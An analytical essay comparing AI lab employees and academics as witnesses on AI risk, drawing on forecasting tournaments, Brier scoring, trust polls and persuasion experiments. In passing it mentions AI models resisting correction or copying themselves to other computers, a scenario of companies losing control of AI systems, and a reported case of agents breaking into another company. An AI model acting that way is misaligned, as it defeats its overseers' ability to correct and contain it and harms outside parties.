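Academics often know more about how to study AI's effects on people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research with human participants, and interviewed 17 of them. Several interviewees complained that technical tests often lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are meant to measure. One of them, a company researcher, said that people invent an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as the measure of goodness.

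Bo and colleagues describe how researchers built tools to explain why an AI system gave a particular answer, assuming that explanations would help people use it well. Experiments then found that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions. Researchers could discover this only by watching people use the system, and psychologists and social scientists have much more practice at designing that kind of study than engineers do.

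Universities also have ethics committees that review experiments on people. Some interviewees said companies and nonprofits lack them. A policy manager at a nonprofit paid for student fellowships at universities partly for this reason. The manager also thought it "very problematic" that people trust the labs' evidence because they assume the labs have the best scientists.

These advantages have limits. The policy manager also said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet", so academics may know how to answer a question without knowing the answer. One reason is cost. An interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people work with AI that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. Of the people surveyed, 71% worked in academia, so some of the praise for academic methods came from people with a professional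 stake in them.

Academic training also prepares people to replicate research, which means repeating a study to check its result. An outside researcher has less reason than an employee to want a company's safety claim to be confirmed. But academics often can't fully replicate a study because the company has withheld its training code, so they have to use open models and hope the result carries over to closed ones.

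Other questions can be answered without access to an unreleased model. How far the EU's independence rule applies to consultants is a legal question, and a lawyer with no AI experience could answer it better than an engineer at Google. Whether instrumental convergence follows from its premises is a question in logic and decision theory. Field quotes the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach to AI safety, anchored in current systems, with a philosophical approach that reasons about far more advanced ones. Lab experience helps mostly with the engineering approach. Academics have no special authority on the philosophical approach either, and many of the people who developed it worked outside universities.

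### From one company's models to society-wide risk

Lab staff often testify about risks to the whole of society after seeing the models of one company. Suppose that an employee has tested an unreleased model and warns a committee that it could lead to a biological attack. The probability of an attack depends on at least three things, namely whether the model gives useful help (*H*), whether someone tries to use it (*T*), and whether the attempt succeeds (*S*):

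$$P(\text{attack}) = P(H) \times P(T \mid H) \times P(S \mid H, T)$$

The employee's tests mainly inform the first term. If they raise *P*(*H*) from 50% to nearly 100%, the estimated risk roughly doubles. But if informed people put *P*(*T* | *H*) anywhere between 1% and 50%, their estimates still differ by as much as a factor of 50, and the tests don't narrow that range. People who study terrorism or run public health agencies might be able to narrow it. The employee's warning is valuable because this kind of attack requires useful help from the model, but it doesn't make the employee an authority on the other two terms.

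Lab researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues sometimes spoke about matters well outside what they could learn from their access. One predicted that if a company kept private a model that could automate AI research, "the FBI would raid them". That could be right, but it is a prediction about the American government. A startup founder thought that researchers overrate the chance of secrecy because they forget that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year. Working on the model doesn't settle that disagreement, and experience in finance or law enforcement might be more useful.

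Access counts for more when the danger comes from the model itself, for example if it resists correction or copies itself to other computers, because fewer of the steps to disaster then depend on people outside the company. A single company's tests can establish that at least one dangerous system exists, which is enough to justify a warning. Reassurance is harder to support because it has to cover every developer's models. A Google DeepMind researcher who finds nothing alarming in Gemini has learned very little about Grok, and employees usually know rivals' unreleased systems only through gossip.

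## Have lab staff been more accurate than academics?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how accurately frontier developers' staff and academics answered the same questions. The evidence is indirect. Researchers have scored experts as a single group, and have compared forecasts by people in different jobs before the outcomes were known. Some well-known people in both groups have also made public predictions that can now be checked.

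The lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said they expected fast progress because they had watched it up close. But knowing a subject well often doesn't make people much better at predicting it. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War. Tetlock then collected checkable forecasts from a wide range of experts. Harford writes that the experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock later identified a small number of people who did much better and called them superforecasters. Studies of AI now use the term for people who finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on a public forecasting site.

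### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability that a forecaster stated and what happened. If the forecaster gives event *i* a probability *p*, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the average over *N* forecasts is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Higher scores are worse.

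Suppose the engineer and the professor from the imagined hearing each make four predictions about a company's next model. The engineer gives each a 90% chance and the professor gives each 60%. If all four come true, the engineer scores 0.01 and the professor 0.16. If only two do, the engineer scores 0.41 and the professor 0.26. If three do, both score 0.21, although the engineer sounded far more certain. In that case, a third witness who had given each prediction a 75% chance would have beaten both, with 0.19.

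Brier scores are only comparable when people answer the same questions, and it takes a lot of questions to tell good forecasters from ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with people in a contest called ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that the contest converts Brier scores to a scale on which 50% means always guessing even odds and 100% means perfect foresight. Superforecasters score 68.9 on this scale and ordinary people 62.8, according to Harford. Since the best human forecasters beat the public by only about six points, any gap between lab staff and professors could easily be too small to detect with a few dozen questions.

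### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 domain experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the institute's scores for the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes are known.

Superforecasters and domain experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. If we treat it as a yes-or-no question, those forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have earned 0.25. Across the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks (standard tests of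 what models can do), superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%.

The climate questions are evidence against the idea that knowing the field made forecasts more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. The experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be chance.

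A lab employee who always expects rapid progress will look like a good forecaster during a boom, whether or not they have special knowledge. The institute's results also combine all domain experts regardless of employer, so they can't show whether people at AI companies did better than professors.

Individual forecasters in the tournament lost to two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. A committee would therefore probably get a better forecast by collecting ten independent ones than by looking for the right expert.

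### Do industry staff and academics predict different things?

The institute's current panel does sort people by job. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts who answer a monthly survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of groups on every question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. They concluded that the groups make much the same predictions, even though individuals within each group disagree a lot.

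Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results out of 408, so there may be a small real difference among the 32. It is hard to tell because the same people answered all the questions, so the comparisons are not independent. Murphy and colleagues also caution that splitting the panel makes differences harder to detect. But if the groups do make the same forecasts, neither will turn out to be much more accurate than the other.

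The panel's categories don't quite match lab staff and academics, though. Only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, and Nvidia is a chipmaker. Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 were professors. A comparison of the two larger groups could therefore miss a large difference between the lab employees and the professors.

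Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, came closer to sampling lab employees, since they recruited research and engineering staff from frontier AI developers and well-funded start-ups. They compared 27 of these with 69 economists and 25 policy specialists, and again found that differences between groups were small compared with those within them. The groups differed most when they had to assume very rapid progress in AI. Under that assumption, the economists expected the US economy to be growing by 3.5% a year around 2050, while the combined group of industry and policy staff expected 5.3%.

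None of these forecasts can be checked before 2030, so it is too early to tell who was right. The sample is also unusual, since Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work, helped pay for both this study and the panel.

### Experts have been too slow

Some of the panel's short-range forecasts can now be checked. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the best score any model would achieve in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, already matching the 2030 forecast. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says such results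 suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

According to a comment under the post, the test had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five, and the forecast of 14% amounted to about two. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them. A miss of three problems is weaker evidence for judging hundreds of experts than the percentages suggest, although it agrees with the results of the 2022 tournament.

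The result was similar the next year. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the longest software tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast this figure for the end of the year, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3.1 hours. That was close to the level the median expert had forecast for more than seven months later.

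Published AI researchers have doubted their own forecasting ability for some time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first large survey in a series by the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators, asked why anyone should expect AI experts to foresee AI progress, given that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It found some hope in the very regular progress of certain technologies, such as computer hardware and solar power, and in the benefit of averaging many people's guesses. A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found signs that its respondents were not accurate forecasters across the range of questions, and that the wording of a question substantially affected their answers. It still ranked AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess. Both surveys questioned people who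 had published papers, a group that includes company researchers as well as professors.

### Forecasters who did better

A group with less impressive credentials did better on similar questions. In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly recruited through X and its newsletter, to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The results are in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

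| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
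| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most benchmarks and poor on revenue, which almost nobody expected to grow nearly fivefold in a year. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were not significantly more accurate than those who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra, who did not work for a frontier developer, came third. Epoch AI didn't break the results down by employer, but the results suggest that people who follow the field closely can forecast benchmarks quite well from public information.

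The FrontierMath question also shows how lab access can help forecasters. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the top score from 2% to about 25%. Before the announcement the median forecast was about 30% too low, and afterwards it was about 10% too high. OpenAI staff who had seen the result early would have had a large advantage over everyone else until the announcement. Staff with that kind of knowledge are worth consulting about the next few months, but nothing in this example suggests that they would know more about 2035.

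### Predictions by well-known people

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In June 2026 Anthropic reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic seems as well placed as any company to meet Amodei's forecast, but it was probably still short of 90% eight months after the latest date he gave for that figure, and two months after he expected AI to be writing essentially all code. Amodei was wrong about the date, but he was much closer than anyone who had expected human programmers to be writing most of Anthropic's code in 2026.

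Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, so people can dispute whether his forecast came true. He also runs Anthropic, which supplied the figure, so he can encourage its engineers to use Claude and influence how the company counts the result. Harford notes that forecasts are often attempts to shape the future. He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that you can only be sure where someone will be tomorrow if you force them to be there. When the head of a company predicts what the company will do, the forecast is partly a plan. That makes it more likely to come true, but its success is weak evidence that the speaker can predict things they don't control.

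Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which companies automate AI research and lose control of the resulting systems. In early 2026 its writers graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on track. They graded themselves, but the result counts against them, which makes it easier to trust. The best-known forecast by a former insider therefore overestimated the pace of progress over a period when the institute's panel underestimated it, though the two answered different questions.

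Elon Musk of xAI wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass "the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025". A few weeks later Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, predicted that there would be no artificial general intelligence in 2025. Marcus was right by most people's definitions, but his vaguer claims have held up less well. His March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was about the method behind today's models, and a year later OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4. Marcus could reply that he meant a wall in reliability or reasoning, and that it is still there. Nobody can settle the matter because the essay set no test or deadline.

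Yann LeCun said in January 2022, when he worked for both Meta and New York University, that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering questions about this correctly within about a year. The mistake counts equally against lab staff and academics, because LeCun was both, and access to Meta's models evidently didn't prevent it. His broader view, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, is harder to check because it has no deadline.

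A writer could support almost any ranking by choosing among these examples. Musk and LeCun make lab people look bad, and Marcus's 2022 essay does the same for professors. People remember bold predictions that clearly failed or succeeded and forget the cautious ones, so the famous cases are a poor sample of what either group believed. Company leaders' views are also a poor guide to those of their staff. The institute's median expert expected much slower progress than Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman did, and the industry panellists did not differ systematically from the others.

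Most of the leaders' larger predictions aren't due yet. *Introducing LEAP* lists several, including Amodei's statement in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Altman said artificial general intelligence would "probably" arrive before January 2029, when Donald Trump's term ends. Neither gave a number or a test for his claim, so people may disagree about who was right even after the dates pass.

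Professional forecasters can also make wording mistakes. The institute asked its panellists to predict what share of them would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of the scenario. Readers of the launch post pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. The institute corrected its report.

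### Forecasts of harm and loss of control

Accuracy about what AI can do differs from accuracy about the damage it will cause, and legislators mostly want to know about the damage. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100. So even if lab staff proved better at forecasting benchmark scores, that would be little reason to prefer their estimates of catastrophic risk.

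AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four categories. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three related questions are too few to show much, but respondents had been far better at forecasting benchmarks. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. OpenAI's staff had an obvious advantage in predicting the answers, since the company itself decided them.

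The ratings also concern what a model could help someone do, not whether anyone tries. Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate, that AI might help with biological attacks within two or three years, could likewise refer to capability or to actual use. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had rated its models as capable of giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts had drastically underestimated such help. That supports Amodei on capability, but it doesn't show that attacks have become more common, and the rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own products.

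Most forecasts of actual harm have not resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a large set of them, collected in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of a model on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. With looser wording, the question would have resolved almost at once, and a critic could fairly have said that the forecasters had expected restrictions much too late.

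Forecasts of the most serious risks are the hardest to score. The median expert thinks that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a 1% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a 10% chance by 2100. Suppose that the engineer gives the 2030 catastrophe a 1% chance and the professor gives it 0.1%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.000001, and both will look like excellent forecasters. A senator who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should then think the professor 50.2% likely to be right and the engineer 49.8%, although the engineer's estimate was ten times the professor's.

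Forecasts of smaller harms can show sooner which forecasters are more accurate. Experts think that if an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that the first will come by 2031, so their forecasts imply roughly a 16% chance by that date. A professor who says 3% and an engineer who says 40% would get very different scores on that question. Such scores could settle which group forecasts harm better only if the institute published them by employer and its panel included more than 20 people from the leading companies.

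## Whom does the public believe?

Most people will never compare forecasters' Brier scores or read the safety tests for a new model, so they mostly judge a warning about AI by what they know of the speaker. Pollsters have asked Americans how much they trust the companies that build AI and the scientists who study it. Psychologists have more directly tested whom people believe by giving different groups the same message and changing only the speaker.

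### Trust in AI companies

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and asked how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Of those surveyed, 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, 38% had not too much, 21% had none and 6% weren't sure.

The share with little or no confidence was 59%, the same as in August 2024. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

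Americans seem to trust the leaders of AI companies even less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none at all. This doesn't show that trust fell between February and September, because Pew asked about any American company that develops or uses AI, which could include a bank, while Quinnipiac asked about leaders.

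Warning the public about AI does not seem to earn a company's leader much trust. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine people in the industry to act responsibly on AI. According to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, the share who did not ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir. Dario Amodei had been warning legislators since 2023, but 75% did not trust him, the same share as for Google's Sundar Pichai and slightly more than for Sam Altman, at about 70%. Some respondents probably knew little about Amodei and would have distrusted any chief executive on the list.

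Much of this distrust seems to concern the companies' motives. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 American adults, 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were leading the development of AI, and 47% thought the opposite (The Decoder, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*). British opinion looks similar. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies.

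### Trust in scientists

None of these polls asked about AI companies and universities side by side. The nearest comparison is an October 2024 survey of 9,593 American adults, reported in a Pew article that Brewminate republished. It found that 76% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, and that scientists rated higher than business leaders. In Pew's 2026 survey, only 33% had at least some confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because one question covers all scientists and the other covers companies' handling of a single technology, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a 43-point gap.

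The public trusts AI researchers less than scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of American adults the same 13 questions about AI science, climate science and science in general. The table gives the results for six of the questions, scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable.

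| Opinion | AI science, Feb 2025 | Science in general, Feb 2025 | Climate science, Nov 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Scientists are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Scientists share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Scientists are unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| The work avoids unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Scientists catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

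AI scientists scored 0.26 points below scientists in general on competence and 0.59 below on trustworthiness. The public seems fairly willing to believe that AI scientists know their subject, but much less sure that they will use the knowledge well. A doctorate mostly certifies competence, so a professor who mentions a degree is reassuring people about what they already doubted least.

Walter and colleagues didn't ask about company and university researchers separately, so some respondents may have imagined a professor and others an engineer at OpenAI. If the low scores reflect distrust of companies, a professor could avoid them by making clear that no company pays their salary, but that won't help if people distrust the technology itself.

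Liberals and conservatives disagreed much less about AI scientists than about other scientists. In 2025 liberals rated AI science only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 for science in general. The gap for climate science in 2023 was 1.32. An October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) also found that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not been politicised, "at least not yet". Pew's 2026 figures suggest that party differences are emerging, at least over AI companies.

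### What AI experts think of the companies

Academics who study AI distrust the companies about as much as the public does. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares Pew surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts from August to October of that year. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public and 39% of experts at private companies.

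The experts as a whole were far more optimistic about AI than the public, so the university experts' doubts about companies may not simply reflect general pessimism. Of all the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Many experts evidently expect a good outcome without trusting the companies to act responsibly. Even among private-sector experts, more than a third doubted that companies would act responsibly.

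Pew's method of choosing experts limits what these figures show about frontier developers. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center listed everyone living in the United States who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences included NeurIPS and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of the 8,377 people on the list, and about 13% of those it emailed completed the survey. It did not weight their answers, because nobody knows what a representative sample of AI experts would look like.

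A "private company" expert in this survey could therefore be a data scientist at a bank or a salesperson who spoke at a trade show. Staff at OpenAI or Anthropic might trust the industry more than these people do because they chose to work in it, or less because they have seen more of it.

The two groups of experts had similar levels of confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 53% of all experts had little or none. The public had similar doubts, and by 2026 the share of Americans with little or no confidence had reached 67%.

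Many Americans support independent oversight of AI. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In the CNBC survey, 36% of young Americans wanted an independent expert body to write the rules for AI, compared with 40% who chose the federal government. Neither poll asked who should sit on such a body, so they don't show that people want professors in charge.

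### Speakers who argue against their own interests

A person can distrust OpenAI and still believe it when it admits that its agents broke into another company. Polls about trust miss this because they ask about an organisation in general, not a particular claim. Surveys also struggle to show what causes trust. *Public perception of scientists* notes the limits of earlier research on which characteristics make scientists seem trustworthy. Experiments can show cause by randomly assigning people to hear the same message from different speakers.

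In an experiment published in 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave American school students a newspaper interview about the powers of the courts. Some students read that the speaker was a convicted criminal, and others that he was a respected public official. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for more lenient courts. When he argued for stricter courts and longer sentences, he was about as persuasive as the official.

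Listeners apparently asked what the criminal stood to gain. Lawyers similarly treat a statement against interest, meaning a claim that could harm the speaker if people believe it, as more reliable than ordinary hearsay, because people seldom invent things that hurt them.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) separated two reasons for expecting a speaker to take a particular side. A speaker has knowledge bias if their background has given them a one-sided view of the facts, and reporting bias if something, such as the audience's opinions, makes them unwilling to say what they know. Participants read a politician's speech that took the environmental side in a dispute over a company's pollution. Those who had been led to expect the opposite position considered the speaker less biased and were more persuaded.

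Listeners expect reporting bias from lab employees, who have salaries to protect, so an employee who warns about the company's model defies that expectation. The warning may still seem to reflect knowledge bias if listeners know that some people join labs because they already worry about AI. It should therefore be most persuasive from someone who joined for other reasons and changed their mind. An employee who says the model is safe confirms the expectation of reporting bias and should persuade few people.

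The size of the effect depends on how often each kind of person would speak up. Goldman's likelihood ratio also applies to warnings and reassurances. For each row below, a listener should multiply the odds of danger by the first chance divided by the second. The numbers are invented and assume the listener starts out thinking danger and safety are equally likely.

| Speaker and message | Chance of this message if the model is dangerous | Chance if it is safe | Listener's new estimate of danger |
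|---|---|---|---|
| Professor with no stake warns | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Professor with no stake reassures | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Employee warns, at a cost to their career | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Employee reassures | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| Employee warns, and alarm might help the company | 40% | 30% | 57% |

Lab employees are more convincing than professors when they risk their careers to warn about AI, but less convincing when they offer reassurance. The advantage in warning disappears if listeners suspect that the company benefits from alarm, for example because frightening claims make its product sound powerful. A warning then carries little risk for the employee, and listeners learn little from it.

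The suspicion that a speaker stands to gain from a warning is a particular problem for chief executives. Amodei asks for rules that would slow every developer, including his rivals, and critics who thought that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to write their own safety rules saw a possible gain for the companies. An engineer who resigns has a better claim to be speaking against their own interests, though a warning can also lead to a book contract or a new career. Participants in Walster's experiment could easily tell that a criminal who argued for longer sentences was speaking against his interests.

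### Disclosing who paid for the research

Disclosing who funded a study can also change how far people believe it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial and in whether they listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or mentioned no funder. The 269 doctors who responded could tell strong trials from weak ones. But the odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had. This was true for both rigorous and weak trials.

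This experiment suggests that people will discount a developer's report that its own model is safe, even if the company tested it carefully. If readers discount careful tests as heavily as careless ones, the company has less reason to run careful tests. It could pay an outside group to repeat the tests, but readers might discount those results too if they know the company paid for them. Unlike the doctors, most people who hear about AI safety tests have no training in judging trials, so the public may find it even harder to give a rigorous company test the credit it deserves.

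Professors with industry funding could lose credibility in the same way. A professor who reassures legislators about AI and discloses a research grant from Google will probably persuade fewer of them than one who has the same grant and doesn't mention it. The House of Representatives doesn't require witnesses to disclose company grants, so professors can benefit from leaving them out.

Kesselheim's experiment is less informative about warnings, because the doctors had to decide whether to prescribe a drug. The cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites are a better guide. Those with company sponsors seldom reached unfavourable conclusions, so when a sponsored study does reach one, a reader has good reason to take it seriously.

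### How to test this for AI

None of these experiments was about AI, so they can't show how much more people would believe a warning about AI from an employee than from a professor. A direct test would give randomly chosen groups the same warning about an AI model, attributed to a different speaker for each group: the company's chief executive, a current researcher there, a former employee, a professor or a government official. It would then repeat this with a reassurance, because the older experiments give reason to expect that the ranking of the speakers will change.

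The test would have to be large. Suppose 50% of the people who hear the warning from the professor agree with it, and 55% of those who hear it from the former employee do. By the usual standards, researchers would need about 1,570 people per speaker for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Five speakers would require about 7,800 people, and testing the reassurance as well would double that number. A typical national poll of 1,300 people, split five ways, could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

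An experiment would also need to record people's views before they read the message, because many people already worry about AI, and a speaker can't change the minds of those who agree from the start.

### Distrusting the companies but agreeing with them

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and most Americans agreed with them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed news of the calls. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, but 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

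Other polls suggest that most people already agreed with the companies' warnings. They give little sign that the companies, by speaking against their own interests, persuaded many people who had not been worried before. In Pew's February survey, 63% of Americans thought that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% thought it was developing too fast. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Pew and NORC worded their questions differently, and the warnings may have made people more certain without changing their answers.

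People's stated trust also differs from their behavior. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% of Americans used AI tools for research, although only 21% trusted the information most of the time or almost always. Some users presumably check the answers, but others may rely on tools they say they distrust. People may likewise discount a company's statements less than they tell pollsters.

Trusting scientists doesn't guarantee that people will believe them, either. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* cites genetically modified food, which about 88% of surveyed scientists considered safe. The share of Americans who agreed fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020, even though scientists remained among the most trusted groups. A professor who tells the public that an AI model is safe could meet the same resistance.

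Journalists and the public seem to disagree about how much weight to give company staff, at least at the New York Times, which quoted mostly technology workers in one sample of its AI articles. The German newspapers and the official panels showed no such preference. People may want to know what OpenAI says even if they don't believe it, so editors who quote company staff aren't necessarily ignoring their readers.

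Readers who distrust a source may later forget that a claim came from it. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students read that an article arguing that an atomic submarine was feasible came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The trusted sources changed far more minds at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) describes their proposed explanation, which they called the sleeper effect: people forget the source, and the message from an untrustworthy one becomes more credible. Later researchers often failed to reproduce the effect. If it does apply to AI, people who at first dismissed a company's reassurance could later find it more credible.

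## Does a warning carry more weight when lab staff give it?

Experiments on speakers who argue against their own interests suggest that a warning might carry more weight when lab staff give it. Public appeals about AI offer some real-world evidence. The signers of the five prominent appeals since 2023 have included professors, religious leaders, and engineers at the companies that build the models.

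### Four appeals before 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organised the pause letter of March 2023. Elon Musk, Bengio and Russell signed it, but no frontier developer paused. The institute says it checked signatures by email, filtered out spam and duplicates, and had staff review the names.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* appeared two months later. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signers didn't have to agree on how to reduce the risk. The organisers asked people to confirm a work email address, and published only the names of sufficiently prominent signers because they thought a selective list would have more authority.

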